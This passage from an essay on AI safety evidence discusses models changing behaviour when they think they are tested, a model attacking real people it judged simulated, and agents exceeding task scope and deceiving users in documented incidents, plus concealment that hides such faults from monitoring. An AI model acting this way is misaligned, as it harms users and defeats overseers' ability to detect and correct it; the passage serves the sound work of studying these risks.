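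The second worry is that models behave differently when they are being tested. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly answer it by pointing out that people's everyday use of agents is not a test, so incidents from real deployments avoid the problem. But they also found cases in which Gemini wrongly treated a real conversation as a test and changed its answers accordingly.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make its behaviour worse as well as better. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it reasoned that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. Such a belief would not protect the volunteer whom the agent was trying to deceive.

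One argument that experiments with weak models can give early warning is that skills usually improve in steps, so people can watch for early forms of dangerous behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this to aviation, where reports of near misses reveal hazards before a crash. If each generation of agents ignores instructions or claims more access than it needs more often than the last, developers have a warning even if every incident so far was minor. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which users or testers caught agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task's scope and used some form of deception.

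That reply is convincing for faults such as recklessness and excessive persistence, which cause visible damage however skilled the model is. It is much weaker for concealment, because a model that gets better at hiding its actions produces fewer reports. Pilots generally know when they have had a near miss, but the user of a deceptive agent may not know that anything went wrong. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026), Verma argued that methods for detecting a loss of control had not kept pace with what models can do. If so, a fall in the observatory's monthly count could mean that agents had become safer or that users had stopped noticing, and posts on X could not show which.
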